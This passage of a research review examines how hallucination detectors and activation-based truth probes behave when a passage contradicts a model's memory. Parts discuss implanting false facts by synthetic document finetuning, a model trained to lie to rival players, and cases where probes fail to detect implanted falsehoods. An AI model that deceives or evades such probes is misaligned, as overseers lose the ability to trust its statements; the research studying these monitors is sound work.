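Some researchers deliberately look for competition between the passage and the model's memory. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) compares how surprising a token is with how surprising the model's next token should be on average. A large gap suggests that the two sources conflict. This is useful for finding conflicts, but a detector that treated the gap as a sign of error would systematically penalise answers that are faithful to a passage the model's memory contradicts.

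### Evidence from altered passages

Early evidence suggested that the model's memory competes with the text it is given. Longpre and colleagues found in their name-swapping experiments that a model's uncertainty rose after a swap, especially on questions close to the training data, and was highest when the model gave neither the original answer nor the substitute. They suggested that a system could decline to answer in such cases, but it would then also withhold some faithful answers.

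Later results look more like models following the passage instead of their memory. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to contain plausible errors. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question without a passage, with the correct passage and with the rewritten one, 15 times in each case. With the rewritten passage, the models answered most questions wrongly in nearly all 15 samples. On questions that a model had mostly answered correctly from memory, its uncertainty stayed low as it switched to wrong answers.

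Zhou and colleagues consider this a dangerous failure because the model is confident and wrong. In a support check it is the desired result, because an answer that follows the passage looks safe. But their experiment doesn't quite measure a conflict penalty. They graded answers against the real world, so a "wrong" answer might match neither the real world nor the passage. Their uncertainty score averages the most confident tokens in a response, which could hide doubt about the word that matters. They also compared the rewritten passage with no passage, while a conflict penalty compares it with the original passage.

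### Evidence from correct passages

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, come closer to that comparison, although their passages were true. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents found by a search.) They set out five rules, or axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a model receives a trustworthy passage:

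| What happens when the model gets the passage | What uncertainty should do |
|---|---|
| It keeps its answer, which the passage supports | Fall |
| It keeps its answer, which the passage contradicts | Rise |
| It switches to an answer the passage supports | Fall |
| It switches to an answer the passage contradicts | Rise |
| It keeps its answer, and the passage is irrelevant | Stay about the same |

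None of the seven uncertainty measures tested on Llama 2 (7B) and Mistral 7B followed all five rules. The tests used 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, with ten samples per question.

The most useful results for a detector test are Llama 2's on PopQA, with a relevant passage chosen for each question. Average semantic entropy fell from 4.88 to 3.05 when the passage corrected a wrong answer, and from 4.68 to 3.11 when it confirmed a right one. (These values come from a formula that uses the model's probabilities, so they aren't comparable with the 0.61 above.) The final values are almost equal, so changed answers looked about as safe as confirmed ones. We would expect this if the model fully accepted the passage over its own first answer.

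The result may not extend to strong priors, and an altered passage in a detector test contradicts something the model knows well. In the cases where the passage changed the answer, the model's initial answer was wrong, and its entropy suggests it was slightly less certain than in the other cases.

Semantic entropy only partly separates answers Llama 2 gives from memory from those supported by a passage. When the model kept a wrong answer despite the relevant passage, its semantic entropy should have risen, but it went from 4.39 to 4.11, which was not a statistically significant change. With passages from an ordinary search, it fell significantly, from 4.16 to 3.55. But 4.11 is still well above the 3.05 and 3.11 of the supported answers, so a threshold between them would catch some memory answers. Soudani and colleagues graded by exact match, so some answers marked wrong may have been right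 but worded differently.

Even an irrelevant passage made the models look more certain. Mistral's average semantic entropy on PopQA was 5.66 without a passage, 3.73 with an irrelevant one and 3.26 with a relevant one, so most of the drop did not depend on the passage being relevant. A tester should therefore use the original passage, rather than no passage, as the baseline for an altered one.

Soudani and colleagues also propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor based mostly on whether the passage supports the answer. Using the grounding checker MiniCheck to assess support, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on PopQA from 0.64 to 0.72. In the Darrieux test, if MiniCheck made no mistakes, the factor would be 0.30 for "English" and 1.15 for "French" if the model had kept that answer. These factors favour the faithful answer, but any conflict penalty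 in MiniCheck would carry over to the corrected score. The correction also can't help when all ten samples say "French", because the count-based version of semantic entropy is then zero and multiplying it by 1.15 leaves it unchanged.

Semantic entropy also struggles with confident errors when the model isn't given a passage. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that it had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them consistently. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found in *HACK* that models also gave wrong answers with high certainty to questions they could answer correctly when asked directly, so ignorance isn't the only cause of confident errors.

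### Scoring support and truth separately

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a detector called FRANQ that combines signals with and without the passage. It estimates whether a claim is true in the real world:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

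AlignScore, a trained grounding checker, estimates whether the claim is faithful to the passage. For long answers, FRANQ then uses the claim's probability with the passage in the faithful case and its probability without the passage in the unfaithful case. For short answers, it uses semantic entropy and a related measure of how much the samples vary. Finally, FRANQ fits these scores to labelled examples so that they can be read as probabilities.

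FRANQ's long-answer version, without its final step, shows how the method treats an injected fact. Suppose AlignScore gives "English" a 0.95 chance of being faithful, and the model gives it a probability of 0.90 with the altered biography and 0.02 without. FRANQ's score is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.86. Suppose the corresponding figures for "French" are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90. Its score is 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.87. Both scores are high, although the answers can't both be true. "English" scores high because the altered biography supports it, and "French" because the model gives it a high probability without the biography.

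Fadeeva and colleagues tested short answers to 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector picks out false answers (higher is better).

| Answering model | FRANQ | Semantic entropy | AlignScore alone | Probability without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.415 | 0.425 |
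| Falcon 3B | 0.711 | 0.623 | 0.666 | 0.556 |
| Llama 8B | 0.647 | 0.637 | 0.432 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.376 | 0.364 |

FRANQ came first for every model, but it led the best rival method by only 0.002 to 0.022. For long answers, the team used 76 questions and told the models to draw equally on the passages and their own knowledge. FRANQ scored between 0.08 and 0.17 there and did not always beat simpler signals.

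In another experiment, more relevant to injected facts, GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as changed dates or people. The team again scored detectors on whether they caught false answers from Llama 3B. AlignScore did no better than rejecting answers at random, which makes sense because an answer can match a false passage perfectly. Among the single signals, the probability without the passage had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.801, compared with 0.780 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did slightly better on a second measure, which rewards rejecting the least certain answers first.

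The team therefore changed FRANQ for this setting to use the probability without the passage even for faithful claims. In the Darrieux example, this would lower the score for "English" from 0.86 to 0.02. The low score is right for checking truth, since her mother tongue was French, but for checking whether the passage supports the claim, it would produce a conflict penalty close to 100 points. The change also assumes that the user knows the sources are unreliable, and it would reject a true discovery as readily as a planted error. The size of the penalty is a prediction, because Fadeeva and colleagues don't report separately how often the signals flagged faithful answers.

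Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata score the passage instead of the answer. They train a small model to predict a passage's usefulness, defined as the average of the resulting answer's correctness and how strongly the passage supports it. An altered biography would get about 0.5 with either answer, because "English" is supported but incorrect and "French" is correct but unsupported. The trained model doesn't take the answer as input, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If it has learned to recognise doubtful passages, it will flag the biography in both.

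### Detectors that treat reliance on memory as a warning sign

Another family of detectors starts from the opposite assumption, that a model with a good passage goes wrong by relying on its memory. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, compute two scores from the model's internal workings. The context score measures how closely each generated token resembles the parts of the passage that the model's attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) focused on. The memory score measures how much the feed-forward layers, which store many of the model's facts, change its prediction of the next token. A response looks more like a hallucination as the memory score rises and the context score falls:

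hallucination score = α × memory score − β × context score

In Llama 2 (7B), 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries labelled by people, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, compared with 0.51 for perplexity. Both results assume that the retrieved text is accurate.

ReDeEP should work well on answers that are faithful to injected facts. The faithful answer, "English", can only come from the passage, so its context score should be high and its memory score low. The answer from memory, "French", should show the reverse, which would let ReDeEP detect it even when the model is confident and perplexity and semantic entropy miss it.

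However, the memory score measures how much the feed-forward layers change the prediction, but not in which direction. If they push towards "French" and the model still follows the passage and answers "English", that push could raise the score for "English". Sun, Zang and colleagues also found that these layers added less when the model already knew the right answer than when it hallucinated. An original biography, which agrees with memory, might therefore produce a lower memory score than an altered one. ReDeEP could have a conflict penalty after all, but a test is needed to determine whether it is positive or negative.

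*SEReDeEP* (2025) combines ReDeEP's two scores with semantic entropy, so any disagreement between the passage and the model's memory could bring back the penalty on faithful answers. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's subtraction but measures both parts differently. Its context score compares the model's next-token predictions after the real documents with those after random ones. Its memory score measures how late in its layers the model settles on a token. LUMINA reached an AUROC above 0.9 on the HalluRAG dataset with four models.

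LUMINA's context score has an odd consequence for known facts. If only two answers are possible, the score is proportional to the square of the change in their probabilities. Suppose a random document leaves "French" at 0.95:

| Passage and answer | Change in probability | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Altered biography, "English" | 0.05 to 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Original biography, "French" | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.0016 |
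| Altered biography, "French" from memory | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.0016 |

The faithful answer to the injected fact looks safest, so the conflict penalty is negative. But the right answer after the original biography gets exactly the same score as the memory answer after the altered one. A threshold that few correct answers trigger would therefore miss most confident memory answers, unless the memory score separates them from correct ones. This matters less in the tasks Yeh and colleagues have in mind, such as summarising news, where the model can't know the answer in advance.

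### An experiment to test the predictions

No published experiment seems to report how often any of these signals flags faithful answers after altered passages compared with original ones. The evidence supports the prediction that answers look safe when the model follows the passage over its prior, at least in small models with weak priors. Nobody appears to have tested whether the penalty is largest for priors of moderate strength, how large it becomes without the passage, or whether ReDeEP and LUMINA favour faithful answers.

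One experiment could test all of these with an open model, which gives access to probabilities and activations. The tester would take several hundred facts for which the strength of the model's prior varies widely, with the usual original, altered and fictional passages. For each passage, the model would write one main answer and ten or more samples. The tester would compute perplexity with and without the passage, along with scores from SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, ReDeEP and LUMINA, and set each threshold on the original passages. The tester would plot the flag rates for faithful and memory answers against the strength of the prior.

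The tester should run the experiment with and without an instruction to use only the passage, since the instruction probably reduces competition between the passage and the model's belief. For short answers, the tester should also record the model's exact probabilities for "English" and "French", because ten samples will often miss an answer with a probability of 5%.

The same measurements would work on facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A tester who saved copies of the model throughout training could see the sampled answers change from "French" to a mix of both answers and then to "English". Semantic entropy should rise and then fall, so the conflict penalty would depend on when training stopped.

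Most real use involves more than a single question about a single passage, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that researchers developed existing methods almost entirely for single-turn question answering. An agent may read a surprising source early and rely on it for many later steps, and each step can look confident because it builds on the one before. Testing signals in that setting would require planting the altered fact in a document that the agent finds for itself and scoring every step that depends on that fact.

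## Testing truth probes on internal activations

A truth probe checks a model's activations for a pattern that tends to accompany true statements, and does not use the wording of an answer or the model's confidence in it. If the activations indicate that a statement is false even when the model generates it with high confidence, a probe could catch errors that perplexity and semantic entropy miss. Injected facts are a hard case because the pattern could indicate either that a statement is true in the real world or that it agrees with the passage.

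### How to train a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed the usual procedure. They took 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran each sentence through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the activation in one layer at the last token, the full stop. The model reads from left to right, so the last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence. This activation, *h*, is a list of 4,096 numbers. After subtracting the average activation, *μ*, they fitted a linear classifier:

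P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp[−w · (h − μ)])

Training adjusts the 4,096 weights in *w* so that true sentences get high probabilities and false sentences get low ones. *w* is known as a truth direction because the probability depends only on how far an activation lies along it. The researchers repeated this training for every layer and tested each probe on held-out sentences. The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards.

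But a probe can be accurate without detecting truth. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes almost always scored false negated sentences above true ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", with an AUROC near 0. They may have learned whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

Whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B but succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

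The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the direction for the sentences alone. A tester should therefore train the probe on prompts in the same format as the test prompts and compare several layers.

### When two labels coincide

True sentences in ordinary training sets, such as "Paris is in France", also tend to be widely believed, likely as text, and what the model would say if asked. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that probes probably capture an overlap between accepted beliefs and objective truth. This would make a probe unreliable on a discovery that overturns an accepted belief.

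*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how misleading it can be when two labels coincide. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game prescribes are therefore always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals. A probe trained only on ally trials could have learned either one.

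Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still there, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost it. The first probe had ranked the rival trials by something closer to the prescribed answer. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a stored copy of the prompt, which stated the bit outright, but in either case the activations still contained the true bit.

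The original biography of Danielle Darrieux has the same weakness as the ally trials, because "French" is true, supported and likely. The altered biography separates some of these properties:

| What the probe reads | "French" after the altered biography | "English" after the altered biography | Conflict penalty in a support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | True | False | Large |
| Support from the passage | False | True | None |
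| The answer the model is likely to give | True if the model answers from memory | True if it follows the passage | Depends on the model |

### Premises and passages

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how context affects truth probes. They gave Llama 2 7B school science questions with a proposed answer, such as June for the month when New York has its shortest day. Before the answer, the prompt listed relevant premises, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and called them correct or incorrect. The table gives the average probability of truth from logistic-regression probes.

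| Premises in the prompt | Right answers, probe trained without premises | Wrong answers, same probe | Right answers, probe trained with premises | Wrong answers, same probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Even the probe trained without premises responded to them. The second row is closest to an injected fact, because the prompt denies something true. The denial moved the readings most of the way to 0.5 without reversing them, so the readings reflected both the prompt and the real world. An altered biography should have a stronger effect, because it supports a particular wrong answer as well as denying the reasons for the right one.

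The probes also responded to irrelevant text. For the probe trained without premises, random characters moved the score about as far as the real premises did, and an unrelated premise moved it 90% as far. Training with premises cut both figures to between 50% and 60%. If a probe's score changes when a tester adds a biography, the change may therefore have little to do with what the biography says. As with uncertainty signals, the fair comparison is between scores with the original biography and scores with the altered one.

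On a second dataset, the prompt described a picture that the model couldn't see. A typical premise was that four children were playing in water, with the conclusion that the children were wet. The best probe gave supported conclusions an average score of 0.90 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.81 when it called the premise incorrect, so the denial had little effect. The model had no prior knowledge of the picture, so the probe may have been responding to whether the two sentences fitted together. Some of the effect may also come from a known flaw in this dataset, where the wording of a conclusion often reveals its label.

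These directions seem to play some part in the model's reasoning. Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama 2 13B's activations for a premise along a truth direction, towards false. The probability of the conclusions that the premise supported then fell by up to about ten percentage points.

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on plain statements transfer to answers based on a passage. They used Llama 3.1 8B with science questions, yes-or-no questions and summaries of news articles, and report that the probes transferred to all three. But they don't describe any altered passages. In the two question sets, the right answer was presumably both supported by the passage and true, so a probe could have done well without using the passage.

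The summaries are better evidence of sensitivity to the passage, since a model is less likely to know the details of a particular news story. But the true and false summaries came from different datasets, so a probe might have picked up a difference in style.

In another of their tests, wrong worked examples before a multiple-choice question barely affected the probes, which scored only the final answer. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the examples concerned other questions and gave the model no reason to change its belief about the one being tested.

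### How context moves the truth direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how a passage changes the truth direction. They told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, then subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one to get a "truth vector". For each statement, they measured the angle between the vectors with and without a passage, and the change in length.

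The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest together in the middle ones. Passages that contradicted the model's memory consistently turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random or irrelevant text did, while agreeing passages turned it at most about 2 degrees further than that text and sometimes turned it less.

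This could produce a conflict penalty in a probe trained without passages. The probe sees only the part of the new truth vector that lies along the old direction:

separation the probe sees = length of the new vector × cos(angle)

Suppose a passage makes the truth vector 20% longer but turns it by 60 degrees. The true and false answers are then further apart than before, but their separation along the probe's direction is only 1.2 × 0.5, or 60%, of what it was. A threshold that worked without the passage may no longer work.

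A larger angle doesn't show what the model now takes to be true. If the passage had completely reversed the model's view, we would expect an angle closer to 180 degrees, but a smaller angle could come from partial acceptance or from the conflict between the passage and the model's memory. The vectors must also partly reflect the instruction to support or refute, which differed between the two responses. The angle did not consistently predict changes in the model's output probabilities. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that a large angle in late layers could warn of a conflict between a passage and memory, but using it as a sign of error would penalise answers that are faithful to the passage.

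### Probes on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues compared ways of implanting false facts and tested the implanted facts with two kinds of probe. They trained the standard probe on layer 35 activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false answers to questions about ordinary entities, such as whether something is a company or a plant. They then applied it to two-option questions about each implanted fact. A question counted as a success only if the probe called the implanted answer true and the original answer false. In the Darrieux test, the probe would have to call "English" true and "French" false.

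The success rate was high for facts in the prompt and for facts implanted by SDF, except for egregious ones. This is the closest published result to a measurement of the conflict penalty for a truth probe, and it suggests that the penalty is small for plausible facts. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the prompts were the most convincing of 20 candidates and the questions closely resembled the probe's training data. When the researchers presented the facts as ordinary chat answers, the probe's readings favoured the injected facts less clearly. The probe was also less reliable in this format, since it often favoured false facts in the unmodified model.

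The standard probe classified prompted facts as true, although the models readily abandoned those facts when challenged, so a "true" reading doesn't show that a model will maintain a claim when challenged. When the researchers warned the models that someone had finetuned them on something false, the probe's readings fell more for prompted facts than for SDF facts.

The second kind of probe was designed to detect the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics with nothing implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. This procedure had a good chance of finding any single direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge.

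The stricter probe caught most of the false facts implanted with SDF. It missed all five about events after the end of the model's training data, which contradicted nothing the model had learned, and three of the five about earlier events. So the evidence that SDF can make a false fact indistinguishable from real knowledge when it contradicts what the model learned comes from three facts, in one layer of a fairly small model. The stricter probe also caught false facts given in the prompt, so they count as less deeply implanted even though the standard probe classifies them as true.

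### Why a detectable fact may still be believed

A probe can separate implanted facts from real ones without detecting disbelief, because the implanted facts all came from synthetic documents, which differ from ordinary text in many ways. The 20 implanted true facts controlled for this, since a probe that reacted to every trace of synthetic text would have misclassified them. When Slocum and colleagues left these true facts out of the training, the probe detected more of the false facts about earlier events, so SDF had evidently left traces unrelated to truth.

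The control couldn't remove every such difference. To see what the probe was using, the researchers broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features people can often interpret. Some features responded to falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and wrong claims about geography. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal or conventional.

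The synthetic documents often presented their facts as surprising, so the probe may have classified facts as false based on that tone. This would be a serious flaw in a detector meant for new discoveries, which papers also often present as surprising. A tester could check for it by implanting true facts in equally excited language and false facts in neutral language.

When a probe classifies an egregious altered fact as false, disbelief is the more natural explanation, because models trained on such facts also rejected them in some behavioural tests. For a subtle fact that the model keeps defending, the probe's result alone is weak evidence that the model disbelieves it.

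### Looking for words of falsehood

Sutradhar and Roger, who tried to train a single model to accept any fact in a special tag, used the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no labelled statements. Gurnee and others published it in July 2026. The lens translates an activation in a middle layer into the words it would push the model towards, using a linear approximation of how the activation affects the model's final layer. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words came from a list of 50 English and Chinese terms for falsehood and confusion, such as "wrong" and "mistaken".

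The table gives the average count at the end of the tag, where the model has just read the fact. All the models were based on Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained by SDF on one fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained by SDF on one fact | A false fact from another SDF model | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
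| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

SDF seems to have removed the signal for the implanted fact but left much of the signal for other falsehoods. In the model trained on the tag, false facts looked almost the same as true ones. Fitting a separate lens to each trained model gave the same results, so a mismatched lens doesn't explain the low counts.

Some of the drop may not come from believing a particular fact, because training weakened the response to falsehoods in the prompt generally. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones.

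The counts were also a poor measure of how firmly the model held individual facts. In the model trained on the tag, a fact's count had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the model kept asserting that fact under push-back. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model gave up facts with higher counts somewhat more often.

The original model's high count seems to conflict with the results from the standard probe, which classified prompted facts as true. The studies used different models and prompts. Sutradhar and Roger supplied a bare sentence, while Slocum and colleagues used the most persuasive text they could get. The methods may also measure different things, because a model can represent "English" as the answer that fits its prompt and still represent the prompt as wrong.

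### Belief or role-play

A model's activations can represent more than one version of the truth at once. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhu, Zhang and Wang that used short stories whose main character might be mistaken. Linear probes on the activations could detect both what the character believed and what was true in the story. A model with an altered biography in its prompt might similarly represent "English" as true in the biography and "French" as true in the world.

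A probe trained on real facts might respond only to truth about the real world, and not to truth within a fiction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), as Poulis and colleagues describe it, identifies the type of truth (empirical, logical or fictional) as a limit on how far a probe transfers. If so, a "true" reading for an injected fact would be some evidence that the model treats the fact as more than fiction. But this evidence is weak, because the standard probe also gave "true" readings for prompted facts that the model later abandoned.

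A useful control would be to run the same probe on a model told to pretend that an altered fact is true. If the probe classifies that fact as true, it can't distinguish belief from role-play.

An injected fact can at least separate truth in the world from support in the passage. The tester can also separate both from the model's intended answer by using the altered biography with two different instructions:

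| Instruction | True in the world | Supported by the biography | Model's answer, if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the biography | French | English | English |
| Answer from your own knowledge | French | English | French |

A probe that tracks truth should score "French" above "English" under both instructions, and a probe that tracks support should do the reverse. If the ranking changes with the instruction, the probe is probably tracking the intended answer. The instruction can also shift the truth direction, so the probe's training data should include both instructions.

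The tester also needs to check whether the probe tracks likelihood, because the answer a model intends to give is also the one with the most probable words. The tester could replace "English" with "the language of Shakespeare", which means the same but is a much less likely phrase. If the probe tracks truth or support, its output should hardly change.

When comparing an original model with one trained by SDF, a tester must also decide whether to train a new probe for each model. Jayabahu compared the two approaches across 14 versions of a system prompt, using the same Llama 3.1 8B throughout. AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 with a new probe for each version, and from 0.875 to 1.000 with one fixed probe. On the version where the new probe scored 0.080, the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. A tester who trains a new probe after SDF could therefore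 mistake a change in the probe for a change in what the model believes. But a fixed probe may stop working because finetuning has altered the activations, so it is best to report results from both probes.

To train a working support detector, the tester can add altered passages to the probe's training data and label each answer by whether the passage supports it. Each altered passage should mention both answers, as the Darrieux biography does, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting whether the answer's words appear in the text. The test facts must differ from the training facts. Training on the same activations with real-world labels might produce an equally accurate truth probe, and neither probe's success would show which version the model believes.

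## Checking the results against real surprising findings

Most of the results so far come from facts that a tester made up. A detector might accept an altered biography of Danielle Darrieux but reject a surprising discovery, or do the reverse after seeing the full argument for the discovery. A tester can find out only by trying real findings that contradict what models have learned.

### How an injected fact differs from a discovery

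Papers on real discoveries argue for their findings, while altered passages only assert their facts. A detector can check "English" against the biography by comparing two sentences, but checking a theorem against its proof means following many pages, which gives the detector's prior more chances to affect the verdict. The conflict penalty measured on injected facts is therefore probably too low for real discoveries when the detector checks support. It is probably too high when the detector checks truth, because a bare assertion gives it little reason to change its verdict.

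An injected fact usually changes one link without changing its consequences. If Iveco made the iPhone 5, Apple's sales figures and the logo on the phone need explaining, and the altered passage explains neither. A detector that compares claims with related knowledge may flag the answer for that reason. The measured penalty would then be too high for real surprising findings, because people who announce a discovery normally have to deal with such objections.

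Some discoveries, though, contradict far more of what a model has learned than any injected fact does. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that some problems are too hard to solve quickly, is false. Computer scientists widely believed the hypothesis and had based hundreds of papers on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. A model has presumably learned from many of those papers, so the test with injected facts could underestimate the penalty for a result like this.

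The new object in an injected fact is also often arbitrary. CounterFact moved Gazi University to Glasgow by random draw, whereas a discovery is usually something specialists had at least considered. Arbitrary facts make the penalty too high, and using plausible replacements removes only some of this bias.

Signs of fabrication in the text can bias the test in either direction. A passage with swapped names often reads oddly, which may cause a detector to flag the answer. If a language model wrote the passage to be as convincing as possible, the detector may accept the answer too easily, since real sources are longer and less direct.

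Finally, other sources contradict an injected fact. A detector that can search the web will find many pages that give Darrieux's mother tongue as French, which may raise its flag rate even in a support check. After a real discovery, new sources gradually begin to give the new answer. The injected test therefore overestimates the penalty for detectors that consult other sources, and the overestimate grows as news of the discovery spreads.

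### Conflicts in real documents

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compares artificial conflicts with text from the web. Its dataset, DRUID, was built from 1,329 claims that seven fact-checking sources had examined. The researchers collected up to five passages for each claim, drawn from the fact-checker's summary and the best-ranked paragraphs in Google and Bing results. Two crowdworkers marked whether each passage was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. This produced 5,490 pairs of claim and evidence.

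Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, then judged whether each claim was true, with and without the evidence. They did the same for CounterFact and ConflictQA, a dataset with many model-written passages. The task is similar to an LLM judge's truth check, although the study doesn't test detectors themselves.

The verdicts Llama gave without evidence conflicted with 97.41% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, 71.16% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA and 58.09% of the supporting passages in DRUID. Hagström and colleagues call such conflicts rare in retrieved text, which doesn't fit the DRUID figure. The figure is high partly because it leaves out about half of the retrieved passages, which took no clear stance or didn't settle the claim. Fact-checkers also pick disputed claims, so an ordinary search would probably turn up fewer conflicts.

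Hagström and colleagues measured how far a passage moved a model by looking at the model's probabilities for three verdicts, "true", "false" and "none". They expressed each change as a share of the largest change possible and counted it as positive if it was in the direction the passage supported. Suppose a supporting passage raises "true" from 0.2 to 0.6, and lowers "false" from 0.7 to 0.35 and "none" from 0.1 to 0.05. Each probability has moved half the possible distance in the right direction, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

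On the artificial datasets, the models followed supporting passages far more than refuting ones, and they often moved away from the refuting ones. On DRUID, they rarely moved away from the evidence, but they also followed supporting passages less. The lower rate of moving away on DRUID matches the warning by Augenstein, a co-author, that invented conflicts exaggerate how often models fail to follow a text.

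The other result, that models followed CounterFact's supporting passages more readily than real evidence, matters more for a detector test. These passages support false claims, so they play the same role as the altered biography that supports "English", and a conflict penalty measured on them would be too low for real findings. CounterFact's refuting passages state the true fact, so a model that moved away from them wasn't favoring a fact it had memorized. Hagström and colleagues suspect that the odd, template-like text confused the models. Only the resistance in ConflictQA looks like a preference for memorized facts.

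No single property of a passage was a good predictor of whether the models would use it. Llama was somewhat less likely to follow long refuting passages, and both models followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more than other refuting passages, perhaps because fact-checkers write assertively and address the claim directly. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a short, direct biography is an easy case. Hagström and colleagues also cite a 2025 follow-up that compared more models and again found differences in how they use evidence.

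Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reversed the usual design by finding questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, then giving the model a real document with the right answer. For example, a model might answer that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and then be given a biography in which the disease is cholera. They used six question-answering datasets and removed any wrong answer that didn't contradict the document.

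The models rarely kept their memory answers. On average, Llama 2 7B did so in 1.6% of cases, gave the document's answer in 77% and some other wrong answer in 21%. The three models in the main results kept their memory answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. Kortukov and colleagues contrast this with Longpre and colleagues, whose models kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases on one dataset and 75% on another.

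That contrast overstates the effect of using real documents. Kortukov and colleagues quote the older figures without rerunning the test on their own models, and they cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 models stuck to their memorized answers less often on the same kind of swapped passages. Newer models may simply follow passages better. The two tests also use different kinds of questions. A model that wrongly answers "malaria" may only be guessing, while one that answers "French" about Darrieux probably knows the answer. Neither design covers well the case of a discovery that overturns settled opinion, because such a discovery contradicts a belief that is both strong and wrong.

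The fact-checking experiment by Sun, Shang and colleagues comes closer, and there genuine evidence corrected fewer than half of the models' confident errors.

Kortukov and colleagues also found that Llama 2 7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer when that answer appeared in the document, a problem that many altered passages hide. For example, a model that had guessed Beyoncé keeps that answer after reading that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé as a guest. Even adding the wrong answer after the words "Unrelated text" raised the share of answers from memory on one dataset from 0.4% to 12%.

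A paper on a discovery nearly always names the view it overturns. But *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* doesn't allow its altered passages to mention the original answer, which probably makes them easier for a model to follow than a real paper. A tester should let the altered passage mention both answers, as the Darrieux biography does.

### Building a companion set

Better altered passages can't remove all of these differences, so a tester should also collect a small companion set of real surprises. The steps would be:

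1. Find a well-supported result and a dated source that records what people expected before it.
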